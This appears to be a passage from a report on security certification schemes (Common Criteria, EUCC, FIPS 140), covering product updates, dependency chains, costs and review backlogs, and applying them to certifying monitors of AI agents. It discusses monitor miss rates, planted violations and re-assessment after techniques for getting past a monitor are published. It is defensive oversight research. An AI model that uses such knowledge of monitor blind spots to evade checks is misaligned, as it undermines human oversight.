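To address the problem of judgement, the regulation normally allows AVA_VAN 4 and 5 only where a specific evaluation method exists, as it does for smart cards and for devices with protective casings, such as payment terminals. It also requires peer assessments of bodies that issue certificates at the "high" level.

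The two approaches now operate side by side. The Swedish certification body CSEC's *302 CCRA-certificate approval* (2025) explains that national bodies in the EU could not issue new certificates under their old schemes after 27 February 2026. Private bodies would take over, and a government body could approve individual certificates to carry the international mark. By June 2026, sec-certs listed 36 EUCC records. Vendors still quote an EAL next to the European grade. The certification body TrustCB's *EUCC certificates* list includes Huawei routers at "substantial" with EAL2, and NXP secure-element products at "high" with EAL5 and AVA_VAN 5.

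Janovsky and colleagues' results give the European choice only slight support. The level of vulnerability analysis tracked severity a little better than the EAL did, but the difference could be chance, and the study excluded the smart cards for which high certificates matter most. The correlations can't show whether the American approach is better, because they compare depths of examination, not ways of running a scheme.

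### What a monitoring tier should grade

Certifiers of agent monitoring can partly avoid choosing between comparability and depth. They could use the tier to grade the strength of the evidence, and report the monitoring system's measured performance and scope separately.

Suppose two vendors test their monitors on the same kinds of violation.

| | Vendor A | Vendor B |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran the test | The vendor | An outside laboratory |
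| Violations replayed | 50 | 1,000 |
| Violations missed | 1 | 30 |
| Measured miss rate | 2% | 3% |
| Highest miss rate consistent with the result, at 95% confidence | About 9% | About 4% |

A scheme that awarded its top tier for a measured miss rate below 2.5% would rank A above B, although the evidence for A is much weaker. If the scheme instead graded only the strength of the evidence and left out the miss rate, B would rank above A, even though A's monitor may be better. Customers need to know both the miss rate and the strength of the evidence, and a single number can't convey both. Basing tiers on the miss rate would also reward vendors for finding a laboratory that stages easy violations.

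The required documentation grows at almost every EAL, while the requirement for the laboratory's own tests stays the same for five levels. In a monitoring scheme, each higher tier could instead require more work from the examiners, such as choosing their own test violations, planting cases in live traffic, or searching longer for unlisted flaws. The vendor would still have to supply documents, but extra paperwork alone would not raise the tier.

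Certificates need a common format for stating scope, or two Tier 2 certificates would be as hard to compare as those for the firewall and the smart card. A profile for coding agents with access to a cloud account, for example, could list the violation types every laboratory must test and the system stages every certificate must mention. Requiring full exact conformance would be premature because, as Patel points out, it is not yet clear what to require of a machine-learning component or how to test it. For now, the profile could specify what vendors must measure and report, without setting the results they must achieve or forbidding additional tests.

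A regulator or large customer could read the separate figures once and set a minimum for everyone it is responsible for, much as the NSA does for classified systems. That would address the concern that buyers want one label and may ignore the rest. A bank's security team might accept only systems with Tier 2 evidence, coverage of at least 95% and a miss rate below 5% for attempts to read customer records. Its branches would then need only a list of approved systems. A hospital could set different minimums using the same certificates.

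Testing whether higher tiers mean safer monitoring will require better data than Janovsky and colleagues had. They recommend that each certificate include the product's identifier in the vulnerability database, so that nobody has to match products by name. A monitoring scheme could likewise use a shared identifier to link certificates to incident reports, and require operators to report how many agents each system monitors. Without those counts, a system that missed ten violations among 1,000 agents would look worse than one that missed two among 50, although the second missed four times as many per agent.

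## What happens when the product changes

A certificate covers one version of a product, and vendors keep releasing new ones. Suppose the laboratory evaluated the imaginary router with firmware 4.2, and a researcher later discovers that anyone on the network can crash it. The vendor fixes the flaw in version 4.3, and attackers can now compare the two versions to work out what the flaw was. An agency must then choose between installing 4.3, which no laboratory has evaluated, and staying on 4.2, which is certified but has a publicly known flaw. The vendor can ask the scheme to extend the certificate to 4.3, but may have released 4.4 by the time the scheme agrees.

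Patel describes whole fleets of devices in which some are patched but no longer certified and others are certified but vulnerable. If security were the only concern, most agencies should install the fix, since a known flaw is usually more dangerous than an unexamined update. The choice is harder when a rule requires the certified version, as US federal rules do for encryption.

A device can also leave its evaluated configuration without any update. An administrator might enable an old cipher suite for one customer's equipment, or turn on a troubleshooting option and forget to turn it off. The certificate stays the same and nobody gets a warning. Patel points out that nobody is responsible for watching for such changes. Certification is designed to inform a purchase, but organisations keep relying on it while they run the product.

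New flaws emerge often enough to make this a routine problem. When Janovsky and colleagues matched certified products to the public vulnerability database, 59% of the matching vulnerabilities had become public after certification. In about 40% of cases, this happened while the certificate was still valid. Many operators will therefore have to choose between installing a patch and keeping the certificate. The 59% is weak evidence about the quality of evaluations, since people keep finding flaws in all kinds of software.

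### Extending a certificate to a new version

Common Criteria handles product updates through a procedure called assurance continuity. CSEC's *Assurance Continuity* (2025) describes the Swedish scheme's version as a way to extend a certificate to an updated product without an entirely new certification.

The vendor starts by writing an Impact Analysis Report, which lists the changes and explains how each affects what the laboratory established. If the effects are small, the scheme treats the change as minor and can extend the certificate based on the report, a process called maintenance. JIL's *Assurance Continuity Practical Cases for Smart Cards and similar devices*, a guide shared by European certification bodies, calls the result a "maintained" product, to which the original certificate also applies. If the effects are larger, the change is major and a laboratory has to re-evaluate the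 product, though it can reuse earlier results that still hold. The effect of a change matters more than the amount of code, so a redesigned menu could be a minor change and a few new lines in the password check a major one. This is a problem for security patches, which are among the updates most likely to touch the functions the laboratory examined.

Maintenance is attractive because it avoids what IC3S's *Assurance Continuity Guidance* (2024), from the Indian scheme, calls "detailed and costly re-evaluation". But it depends heavily on the vendor's judgement. IPA, the agency that runs the Japanese scheme, allows maintenance only when the vendor can verify, without an outside evaluation, that a change is harmless. IPA also requires vendors that use maintenance repeatedly to compare each new version with both the previous version and the product the laboratory originally evaluated. Otherwise,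 small changes could add up to a very different product without anyone having examined their combined effect. Maintenance also leaves the certificate's expiry date unchanged, according to IPA's *Impact Analysis Report Preparation Guidance*.

The stated purpose of the international rules, CCRA's *Assurance Continuity* (2021), is to get assured products to customers "in a timely and efficient manner". To check how this worked for security flaws, Janovsky and colleagues looked for maintenance updates to products in which a vulnerability had become public between certification and the update. They found 25 and read them.

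One example was the fix mentioned earlier, which came three years after certification for flaws that were already public when the product was certified. Another vendor left a vulnerable feature in the product and changed the manual so that customers would keep it switched off. Several vendors wrote that a vulnerability was outside the evaluated boundary and gave their reasons only in the Impact Analysis Report, which is confidential. They may have been right, but customers can't check. Janovsky and colleagues recommend publishing these reports. They chose these examples as the most troubling of the 25, so the examples don't show how often maintenance goes wrong.

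Flaws don't seem to end many certificates early. The researchers found 43 certificates that had lasted less than a year, which suggests somebody withdrew them, and only two of those products had a recorded vulnerability. A customer therefore shouldn't assume that a product whose certificate is still listed has no known flaws.

### Active, historical and revoked

FIPS 140 certificates also name exact versions, so a vendor that patches a validated module has to return to a laboratory and the CMVP. The CMVP offers shorter routes for some changes, including one for fixing published vulnerabilities. From April 2022, NIST accepted updates to FIPS 140-2 modules only if they left the certificate's end date unchanged, so validating a fix did not keep a module on the active list any longer.

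When a module's time on the active list runs out, the CMVP moves it to a historical list. Agencies may keep using a historical module in existing systems but may not choose it for new ones. If the CMVP revokes a module's certificate, agencies have to stop using it.

FIPS 140-2 certificates stayed active through 21 September 2026, and then all became historical at once. *FIPS 140-2 Sunset* (Ivezic, 2026) describes the effects on purchasing and existing systems. The change in status did not make the modules any weaker, and NIST advised agencies to keep using them until FIPS 140-3 replacements became available.

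Few replacements were available for some purposes. Hurst (2026), in *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?*, counted 854 FIPS 140-3 records in December, of which only 23 covered either of two new standard algorithms designed to resist quantum computers. An organisation could therefore face a deadline for adopting these algorithms before a suitable validated product was available.

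Expiry by date is crude, because it demotes a sound old module and does nothing about a flawed new one. But it takes effect without anyone having to notice or admit a problem. The three statuses are also more useful than a yes or no, since "existing systems only" gives current users time to replace a product that new buyers should avoid.

### Certificates that rest on other certificates

A manufacturer can't always fix its product alone. Many products get their encryption from OpenSSL, whose version 3.5 added the two new algorithms in April 2025. The certificate for its validated module followed in November 2026, about 19 months later. Only then could other manufacturers start building the validated version into their products. Hurst adds that some manufacturers compile OpenSSL into their own programs. Updating OpenSSL on the server doesn't change such a program, so the customer has to wait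 for the manufacturer to update it.

Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues mapped these dependencies for Common Criteria in *Chain of trust* (2024). They searched the documents of 5,394 certified products for the certificate numbers of other products. They then trained a classifier to tell whether a reference pointed to a component or to an earlier version, and it was right about 90% of the time. About 62% of smart-card products reused a certified component or its evaluation, compared with under 3% of products unrelated to smart cards.

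A few chips supported a large share of the cards. In November 2023, 23% of all valid smart cards relied on the same ten products. The most widely used was an Infineon chip with the library that caused the ROCA flaw, and 77 other certified products depended on it directly or indirectly. (The paper's summary makes a broader claim, that about a dozen components underlie at least 10% of all certified products, but the detailed figures are for smart cards.)

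Building on certified components saves work, because the card's vendor only has to show that it uses the chip properly. But when somebody finds a flaw in the chip, everyone who built on it has to find out. In their earlier study, Janovsky and colleagues describe how slowly this happened with the ROCA flaw. In June 2017, an incident report from an Austrian e-health provider went to all EU member states. It named two affected card products and the company that had assembled them, but not Infineon. Estonia's identity cards used a different certified chip with the same faulty library, so the report did not alert the Estonian government, which didn't learn of the problem until September.

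Components also age, so the German and Dutch schemes require the oldest certificate in such a chain to be re-evaluated every 18 months. Janovsky and colleagues found that about 1% of products in the Dutch scheme and 23% in the German one broke this limit, although some re-evaluations may have gone unpublished. They also found 14 products that were certified while relying on a component whose certificate had already been archived. One network connector certified in June 2023 used a smart card whose certificate had been archived almost three years earlier. The vendor may just have failed to update its documents, but a buyer would have had to follow the reference to discover that the card's certificate was archived.

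Agent monitoring could easily develop the same structure, because many vendors are likely to build their monitors on the same few AI models. If a developer changes or retires one of those models, every certificate that depends on it is in doubt at once. Each certificate would have to name the underlying model and its exact version, so that the scheme could find all the affected products with one search.

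### Certifying the way a vendor makes changes

The EU's scheme, EUCC, partly addresses the patch dilemma. A vendor can ask the laboratory to evaluate its patching procedure along with the product. After that, the vendor may release certain patches without prior approval and has five working days to notify the responsible body.

| Kind of patch | What happens after the vendor releases it |
|---|---|
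| It affects only functions outside the evaluated boundary | The vendor reports it, and the certificate stays as it is |
| It is a minor change of a type agreed in advance | The laboratory reviews it, and the certification body updates the certificate |
| It fixes a confirmed vulnerability with critical effects | The laboratory re-evaluates the product while customers are already using the patch |

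Under the arrangement in the last row, customers can install an urgent fix without waiting for the laboratory, which deals with the worst form of the dilemma. For a short time they rely on the vendor's procedure instead of an examination of the new version. That seems reasonable when the alternative is leaving open a vulnerability that attackers already know about.

Patel considers two options that go further for software that changes every day or week: certifying the process that produces each version and spot-checking a sample, or certifying a small core that rarely changes. Either would make a certificate mean less than it does now, and no scheme has a workable version yet. An online service is even harder to certify, because the vendor runs the only copy and customers have no configuration of their own to check.

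For changes in settings, Patel mainly recommends the status command, which an administrator could run to check whether a device is in its evaluated configuration. This is clearly feasible, since cryptographic modules have had indicators for their approved mode for years, and Janovsky and colleagues mention vendors that supply a tool for checking the configuration. They also suggest an online service that would report whether a certificate is still valid, similar to the one browsers can use for websites' digital certificates. An operator would need both, because a device can still be in its evaluated configuration after the scheme has withdrawn its certificate.

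A monitoring system could have a similar command that compares its model version, prompt, alert threshold and list of connected tools with those on the certificate. The command could not tell whether the same people were still reading the alerts, and it could miss a change to a model hosted by another company if that company updates the model without changing its name. To catch such a change, the operator could replay the same fifty recordings every night and look for a shift in the monitor's scores beyond their normal variation. Somebody outside the vendor should collect the results, for the same reason that an agent should not write the only log of its own actions.

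### When only the attackers change

A product can become less safe even if nobody changes it. *Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) centres its critique of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act on this problem. The Act sets security requirements for products with digital elements and applies in full from December 2027. It requires a manufacturer to assess a product once, and again only after a "substantial modification". If somebody releases an AI tool that makes a certain kind of camera easy to break into, the manufacturer doesn't have to reassess the camera, because the camera itself hasn't been modified.

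Mayoral-Vilches cites data showing that the median time between a vulnerability's publication and its exploitation fell from 771 days in 2018 to zero in 2025. Mayoral-Vilches proposes continuous conformity, in which an AI system keeps attacking and defending the product for as long as it is in use, and a material shift in attackers' abilities reopens the assessment. In a test on two robots, such a defender cut the share of objectives an AI attacker achieved from 79% to 14% on a humanoid and from 75% to 8% on a lawn mower. Mayoral-Vilches's company, Alias Robotics, develops this kind of defence, so an independent test would be more convincing.

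The critique is too hard on the Act in one respect, because the Act also requires manufacturers to handle vulnerabilities and issue updates throughout a product's support period. But it is right about what triggers a new assessment. Common Criteria already has a procedure, called re-assessment, in which a laboratory tests an unchanged product against newer attacks. Someone has to request it unless a rule like the 18-month limit makes it automatic. For a monitoring system, the equivalent of a newer attack would be a published technique for getting past the model inside the monitor. Such techniques should trigger re-assessment under a certification scheme, as should changes to the system.

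### Sorting the changes to a monitoring system

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal led by the auditing institute AVERI, notes that a correct finding about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. Auditors would therefore state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would lapse automatically when an important assumption no longer holds. They would review slow-changing areas such as governance once or twice a year, new releases and serious incidents as they happen, and leave fast-changing areas such as configuration to continuous automated checks. The paper acknowledges that there is no consensus yet on how large a change should require recertification.

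*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) offers one way to decide whether evidence still holds after a change. Each piece of evidence lists the components it depends on and how much it depends on each. If the dependency is critical, a patch to the component calls for a review, a minor change calls for a new test, and a major change makes the evidence invalid. Each response is one step milder if the component is merely relevant, and milder again if it is peripheral. In the paper's invented example, a refund agent gets a completely new model. The evidence that the system stops oversized refunds becomes invalid, but the evidence about how quickly staff detect problems still stands.

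Srivastava also limits permission to operate to 90 days in the tier that needs the closest monitoring, 180 days in the next and a year in the other two. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has tested any part of the scheme. It also has no rule for small patches that add up, a problem that Japan's rule for repeated maintenance addresses.

The size of a change to an AI model is a poor guide to its effect, since a few words in a prompt can alter the model's behaviour more than a long rewrite. Measuring the effect is often easier than arguing about it. A router's vendor has to explain in writing why a change is harmless because re-evaluation is slow and expensive, but a laboratory can replay a thousand recordings through a monitor in a day. It therefore makes sense to rerun the tests after any change to the monitor's inputs or decision method, and to require a new assessment only when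 a change makes the existing tests unsuitable. The table sorts some likely changes on this basis.

| What changes | Record it, but take no other action | Rerun the affected tests | Start a new assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor's model | The same model moves to another server | The vendor installs a newer version | The vendor replaces fixed rules with an AI model |
| Monitor's prompt | Someone corrects a comment that the monitor never reads | Someone changes any wording that the monitor reads | The company forbids a whole new category of actions |
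| Alert threshold | It moves within a range that the laboratory has tested | It moves outside that range | The system starts blocking actions without human review |
| Monitored agent | The operator runs a few more copies | The operator switches to a new model | The agent stops fixing bugs and starts paying invoices |
| Tools | The operator removes one | The agent gets a new tool that writes to the log | The agent can now start other agents |
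| Reviewers | A trained colleague replaces one of ten | Half the team leaves, or alerts per person double | The company hands the work to a contractor or an AI model |

When the threshold changes, the laboratory doesn't have to run the monitor again if it has kept the monitor's score for every recording. It can use those scores to calculate the miss rate and false-alarm rate at any threshold. If the threshold falls, the laboratory still has to check that reviewers can cope with the extra alerts.

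A new agent model needs a rerun even if the monitoring system hasn't changed. Griffin and colleagues' results, described earlier, show how much a monitor's miss rate can depend on the source of the violations. Replacing the agent could similarly change the miss rate, because the new model may break rules in ways the old one didn't.

A certification scheme should compare an updated monitor's results with the original assessment as well as the latest one. If it accepts any update that raises the miss rate by no more than one percentage point, a monitor that began by missing 5% of violations could be missing 10% after five updates, despite passing every test.

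### A six-month assessment of an agent that changes every two months

Suppose a laboratory begins assessing a monitoring system on 1 January, and the operator replaces the agent's model every two months.

| Period | What the laboratory and the scheme do | Agent's model |
|---|---|---|
| January and February | The laboratory records the agent's activity and replays it through the monitor | A |
| March and April | It plants violations in live work | B |
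| May and June | It writes its report, and the scheme reviews it | C |
| From 1 July | The scheme issues the certificate | D |

The replay results in the new certificate are for model A, which the operator retired four months earlier. Starting a full assessment for every new model would not help, because each assessment would still finish four months after its model was retired. Three assessments would always be under way at once, adding up to 36 months of assessment for every year of operation.

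A better plan is to separate the findings that depend on the agent's model from those that don't. The six-month assessment can establish whether the log captures every tool, whether alerts reach a person and whether that person can stop the agent. These findings should still hold after a change of model as long as the tools and the volume of alerts stay much the same. Assessors need to measure the miss rate and false-alarm rate again for each model, using new recordings. If recording and replaying take two weeks per model, six model changes a year require 12 weeks of testing.

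If the operator switches models before testing, the system runs without a current miss rate for 14 days out of every 61, or 23% of the time. If the laboratory gets the new model two weeks before the switch, the gap disappears. If the new model turns out to raise the miss rate from 3% to 12%, the operator can then keep the old one until the vendor has adjusted the monitor.

Planted cases are too slow to repeat in full for every model. At 20 a month, an examiner can plant only 40 before the next replacement. Even if the system catches them all, the examiner can conclude only that it misses less than about 7%:

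1 − 0.05^(1/40) ≈ 0.072.

During the 15 months needed to support a claim of less than 1%, the operator would replace the model seven times. But the examiner plants many of these cases with a script, which behaves the same whichever model the agent uses. It would be reasonable to pool the scripted cases over a year to check the log, the reviewers and the means of stopping the agent, and to use the two-week replay to measure the monitor's performance on the current model.

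All of this assumes the operator decides when to switch models. If the agent runs on a model that another company hosts and replaces without notice, nobody can test the new model in advance. The scheme could mark the miss rate as out of date from the day of the change, and the operator would have to decide whether to restrict the agent until new results arrive.

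## What certification cost and how long it took

Each repeated test takes money and an assessor's time. Critics of Common Criteria complained about the price and the delay. In FIPS 140, government reviewers' time was the scarcest resource, and in 2024 modules spent about two years in the government's part of the process.

### The bill for one product

A vendor seeking certification pays the laboratory's fee, any government fee and its own staff for their work. The most useful US figures by level date from the mid-2000s, when a NIAP official, citing feedback from the laboratories, gave these ranges.

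| Level | Typical products | Cost of testing | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAL2 | Firewalls, routers and switches | $100,000 to $170,000 | 4 to 6 months |
| EAL4 | Operating systems | $300,000 to $750,000 | 1 to 2 years |

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, examined the US scheme in *Information Assurance* (2006). Vendors could choose among ten laboratories and negotiated the fee, so prices varied by laboratory as well as by assurance level. GAO's charts of laboratory data for EAL2 to EAL4 go no higher than $350,000 and 25 months, which suggests that a $750,000 evaluation was unusual.

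Government fees are a separate cost. NIAP once planned to start charging for its review of evaluations, when its funding had fallen significantly. The CMVP already requires a laboratory to pay NIST a cost-recovery fee before a reviewer takes up its report. Collecting the fee can itself cause delay. Jason Lawlor of the testing company Lightship Security said in a talk, *Navigating the FIPS 140-3 Process* (Lawlor, 2025), that when part of the US government shut down in October 2025, the CMVP's reviewers counted as essential staff but the people who handled the fees did not.

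The cost of the vendor's own work is easy to underestimate. Laboratory officials told GAO that vendors needed about six months on average to prepare their documents before testing could begin. If three engineers who each cost $150,000 a year spent those six months on the documents, the vendor would pay $225,000, more than the laboratory charged for an EAL2 evaluation. A training session at the ICCC, the international Common Criteria conference, also listed the costs of repeated exchanges with the laboratory, rework after a badly chosen scope, and maintenance after certification. The ICCC (2025) programme included a talk on the "escalating cost" of compliance for developers, so cost was still a concern in 2025.

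Vendors and laboratories also disagreed about how long an evaluation took, partly because they measured different periods. GAO found that laboratories counted from the signing of the contract to the end of testing, while vendors counted from their decision to seek a certificate until they received it. Nextgov's *GAO* (2006) reported that a Cisco official said six months would be ideal but 10 to 18 months was common. The two accounts are compatible, since six months of preparation plus four to six months of EAL2 testing already comes to 10 to 12 months.

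The delay also affected buyers. Of the 18 agencies in GAO's survey that had bought evaluated products, 10 said the products on the list of evaluated products were not the latest versions, and 7 said the list lacked products they needed.

In return, vendors got some useful repairs. NIAP officials told GAO that nearly every evaluation uncovered software flaws and that an evaluation led to two or three fixes on average. At $135,000, the middle of the EAL2 range, each fix cost roughly $45,000 to $68,000. That would be good value for closing a hole that attackers could have used, but poor value for correcting a misprint in the manual. One laboratory had evaluated 90 products and found documentation flaws in all of them. Officials at six of the seven vendors GAO visited also said that evaluation had improved how they developed products, a benefit that the cost per fix leaves out.

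Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007) reports that Jonathan Shapiro, the critic of the Windows 2000 certificate, thought evaluation did some good but was "not cost-effective". GAO could not settle the matter because NIAP had not measured whether its programme worked.

### Who is priced out

The cost of an evaluation depends very little on how many copies the vendor sells. A presentation published by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, puts the cost of Common Criteria at far below one euro per unit, because vendors have sold certified products in enormous numbers. A $500,000 evaluation adds 5 cents to the price of each chip if the vendor sells ten million, but $2,500 to the price of each specialised firewall if a small company sells 200. The presentation also estimates that evaluating a product during development adds only about a month, but this requires the vendor to plan for certification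 from the start.

Some manufacturers avoid Common Criteria certification altogether. *Common Criteria Statistics Report for 2022*, by the Spanish laboratory jtsec, mentions time and cost among their reasons and notes competition from other standards. jtsec had started 60 evaluations under LINCE, a lighter Spanish scheme, and only three under Common Criteria. Demand for Common Criteria has nevertheless held up worldwide. Checa's *Common Criteria Statistics 2024* counts 382 certifications in 2024, the third-highest total ever, after a record 470 in 2023. These totals don't include vendors that never applied because of the price.

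A small vendor can avoid much of the expense by building on a component that is already certified. Lawlor advises companies to consider adopting a validated open-source module or rebranding a version of OpenSSL's. Lawlor also recommends drawing the smallest usable boundary, since a vendor gets "no brownie points" for a larger one. GAO likewise said that vendors raised their own costs by including features in their Security Targets that agencies didn't need. Limiting the scope is sensible budgeting, but the savings also give a vendor a reason to leave out a component that the security claim depends on.

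In agent monitoring, operators are the companies most likely to be priced out. A vendor with 1,000 customers could spread a $500,000 assessment of its monitor at $500 each. But an assessment of the whole system covers one operator's logs, reviewers and means of stopping the agent, so that operator would have to pay for it alone. An operator whose agent saves it $200,000 a year will either go without a certificate or stop using the agent. Smaller operators would need something cheaper, such as a certified monitor plus a short local test with planted cases.

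### The FIPS 140 backlog

According to NIST, vendors, laboratories and the CMVP no longer have enough people to handle the number and complexity of cryptographic modules. NIST was discussing automation with industry by October 2020, weeks after the CMVP began accepting FIPS 140-3 submissions.

The CMVP started reviewing those submissions in 2022. By early 2024 it had completed only 19, according to *Resolution on the CMVP’s FIPS 140 Queue* by Corsec, a consultancy that helps vendors through the process. The government's part took 647 days in October 2023 and 728 in May 2024. For modules under the older FIPS 140-2, it took about 400 days.

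On 21 February 2024, the CMVP proposed a provisional certificate, later renamed an interim one, for modules that laboratories had submitted before 2024. These modules would get a lighter review, with an approach to laboratories' reports that Corsec describes as "trust but verify". The certificate would last one year, which the CMVP extended to two after objections. The CMVP also dropped a demand that nearly all these vendors convert their reports to a new format, because no report in that format had yet led to a certificate. It began issuing interim certificates in June. Vendors that chose one had no guarantee that agencies would accept it.

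The queue was still long in September 2025. Lawlor counted 236 modules in process, with another 243 at an earlier stage of testing, and estimated that the programme had about 15 staff. The programme had issued seven validations in August and September combined.

An Amazon module that joined the queue in May 2025 took 377 days to reach the final stage, according to sec-certs' *AWS Nitro Card Security Engine SSMAE*. It spent 329 of those days waiting for a reviewer. The review took 25 days, the laboratory took 9 to answer the comments, and the CMVP took 14 to deal with the answers. Adding laboratory staff could have saved Amazon at most 9 days at this stage.

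Some delays happen before a module enters the queue. Geomys' *Go and FIPS 140 February update* (2026) describes two versions of the Go programming language's cryptographic module. The first had been in review for 79 days without a comment. The second had passed its algorithm and functional tests but could not enter the queue because it lacked a separate certificate for its source of randomness. The laboratory had apparently not asked for some data that a new test procedure might require, and Geomys could not find a published copy of the procedure.

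By 24 November 2026, the list was down to 182 modules. NIST named 174 of them and gave the stage each had reached.

| Stage | Modules |
|---|---|
| Waiting for the fee | 2 |
| Waiting for a reviewer | 12 |
| In review | 72 |
| Laboratory answering comments | 50 |
| CMVP considering the answers | 20 |
| Waiting for the laboratory to resubmit | 15 |
| Final stage | 3 |

Of the 12 waiting for a reviewer, eight had joined that stage within the previous four weeks. The other four, all from SK hynix, had been there since 2025. The total had fallen by less than a quarter since September 2025, but most new submissions no longer waited many months for a reviewer to read their report. Laboratories and vendors now accounted for a larger share of the remaining delay, and one Cisco module had been waiting for its laboratory's answers since January.

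### Estimating the wait from the length of the queue

Little's law, a basic result in the study of queues, connects three averages:

time in the system = number in the system / completion rate.

If a clinic has an average of 12 patients in the building and finishes with 6 an hour, a patient spends an average of two hours there. This relationship, Little's law, applies whatever order the clinic sees patients in, as long as the averages cover the same period and patients arrive about as fast as they leave during it.

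For the CMVP in September 2025, there were 236 modules in process and seven completions in two months, or 3.5 a month. The law gives

236 / 3.5 ≈ 67 months,

or more than five and a half years. A vendor who saw this estimate might have given up on the US government as a customer.

But seven completions is a small count. Even if the CMVP worked at a steady pace, it could by chance complete seven modules in two months when its true two-month average was anywhere from about 3 to 14, so the estimated wait would range from under three years to 14 years. And the pace wasn't steady, because the CMVP can clear a batch of modules in one month and spend the next on comments.

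A longer period gives a more realistic answer. Hurst's count of 854 FIPS 140-3 records in December 2026, set against the 19 validations of early 2024, implies about 25 new ones a month over 33 months. At that rate, the wait in September 2025 would have been

236 / 25 ≈ 9 months.

The Amazon and Intel modules described earlier, both in the queue that September, took about 12 and 11 months respectively. The nine-month estimate is a little low, perhaps because the 33 months include the burst of interim certificates, but it is much closer than 67.

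The law also applies to a single stage. With 12 modules waiting for a reviewer and about 25 a month moving into review, the average wait would be about two weeks. The average does not show long waits like those of the SK hynix modules, so a scheme should also publish its longest waits.

### What shortened the wait, and what reviewers gave up

NIST says the interim certificates greatly sped up its work, but Lawlor says the 2024 measures did not shorten timelines significantly. Both could be right, since the interim route cleared old reports but did not directly help a vendor that applied in 2025. Vendors who had applied before 2024 and wanted a full certificate may have waited longer, because the CMVP planned to finish the interim requests first and spend less time answering questions.

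Judging by the timing, the CMVP's later use of "focused reviews" for some modules, such as Level 1 software, seems to have mattered more for new applicants. Lawlor reported the plan around the start of October 2025. The program aimed to cut the queue to six months by the end of the year and eliminate it by mid-2026. Amazon's module reached a reviewer in April 2026, and by November most new arrivals had been waiting only days or weeks. NIST was also introducing automated processing of reports in the new format, and the number of submissions may have changed, so it's impossible to say how much of the improvement came from focused reviews.

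A focused review presumably leaves part of the laboratory's report unchecked. Vendors pay the laboratories, so the government's review is the main independent check on their work. A module's level is only a partial guide to the consequences of a mistake, which weakens the case for concentrating the savings on Level 1 software. Level 1 modules include encryption libraries that other companies build into many products. A mistake in one of these could affect more people than a mistake in a Level 3 device with a few hundred buyers.

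To measure what focused reviews miss, the CMVP could fully review a random sample of the modules that received one. If it checked 59 and found no serious fault that the focused review had missed, it could conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of all such modules had a missed serious fault. This would take much less time than reviewing every report in full.

Interim certificates postponed some of the work. The CMVP will extend a two-year interim certificate to five years if the laboratory submits an update, and the first interim certificates reached their two-year limit in June 2026. The short term limits how long agencies rely on a lighter review. But if every vendor renewed this way, reviewers would have to handle a two-year certificate two and a half times as often as a five-year one.

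### What software can check

NIST's automation project could save reviewers' time without reducing how much of the evidence is read. Celi and colleagues describe the existing process as "heavily manual". In their prototype, the laboratory submits its evidence as structured data, and software looks for inconsistencies that a reviewer would otherwise have to find. The laboratory gets the result immediately and must correct any errors before the system accepts the submission.

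This could shorten the exchange of comments, the stage that 70 of the 174 named modules had reached in November 2026. The laboratory can fix a missing field in minutes if the software catches it on the day of submission, but has to reopen a finished job if a reviewer finds it months later. Filters also remove test requirements that don't apply to a module, so nobody has to explain, for example, why a software module lacks tamper-evident seals.

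The prototype described by Celi and colleagues can issue a certificate once the evidence catalogue and the security policy are complete. These documents can be complete and still wrong, as in the case of the router with nine of its twelve cipher suites. Evidence from tests in which somebody operates the module is the hardest to automate, although software may help laboratories collect the logs. The project was still revising its draft guidance in late 2026, so the prototype probably did little to shorten the queue.

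Software could take over several steps in assessing a monitoring system. It can check that the vendor has supplied every document, replay recordings, calculate error rates, compare two logs for missing entries, confirm that the model version matches the certificate, and run the scripts that plant violations in live work. People would still need to decide what belongs inside the boundary, whether the test violations resemble the operator's real risks, and how serious a failure is. AI models can help search for unlisted flaws and could make that search much cheaper. But if the examiner uses the same model that runs inside the monitor, the search may share the monitor's blind spots, so the certificate should name the model used.

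### Assessing agents as fast as they change

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for audits of the leading AI companies. At the lowest, which they describe as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, auditors get more access to confidential information and examine more of the company. The top two are not yet feasible. AVERI roughly estimates that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at the first level, $1 million or more at the second, and several million dollars a year at the top two. These audits would examine a company's safety and security practices as a whole, so an assessment of one monitoring system might cost less.

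If the operator changes its agent's model every two months and orders a new first-level assessment each time, it will spend $1.8 million to $3.6 million a year. At the second level, it would spend at least $6 million. The earlier plan of one full assessment and a two-week replay for each new model is much cheaper. If a full assessment takes four assessors six months, or 24 person-months, and a replay takes one assessor two weeks, six replays add about an eighth to the cost of the full assessment. The first-level total would then be roughly $340,000 to $675,000 in a year with one full assessment.

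Assessor time may limit certification more than money does. A pool of 20 assessors, a little larger than the CMVP's staff, would have 200 person-months a year if each worked ten months after holidays and training. That is enough for eight full assessments. The table shows how many systems the pool could keep certified under different plans.

| Plan for each system | Person-months a year | Systems the pool could cover |
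|---|---|---|
| A full assessment for each of six new models a year | 144 | 1 |
| A full assessment every two years, and a two-week replay for each new model | 15 | 13 |
| The same, but software cuts each replay to two days of an assessor's time | 12.6 | 15 |
| The same, and the full assessment also takes half as much work | 6.6 | 30 |

Replay is the easiest step to automate, but automating it lets assessors cover only two more systems, because the full assessment takes most of their time. Halving the work of the full assessment doubles the number of systems covered. To cover more systems, a scheme would therefore do better to invest in tools for examining logs, planting cases and searching for flaws than in faster replay.

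If 20 operators apply each year and the pool can complete eight assessments, the backlog grows by 12 a year. After two years, 24 systems are waiting, and a new applicant can expect to wait three years. By then the operator will have changed its agent's model 18 times. The scheme would come under the same pressure as the CMVP to accept lighter reviews. Before the queue forms, it should decide which checks to shorten first. Each certificate should then list any of those checks that the assessors left out.

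## Who pays, who relies, and how certification becomes a checkbox

A vendor facing a long queue and a large bill has good reason to look for the easiest way to get certified. Anderson and Fuloria argue that certification programmes most often fail because of bad incentives, for example when nobody powerful loses money if a certified product is faulty.

### Certificates and used cars

Their argument starts with the economist George Akerlof's model of a used-car market. In a town with 100 cars for sale, 50 are reliable and worth $2,000 each, and 50 are "lemons" worth $1,000. Only the sellers know which are which. Buyers might offer the average, $1,500, but the owners of good cars won't sell at that price. Soon almost every car on the market is a lemon, and the price falls to about $1,000.

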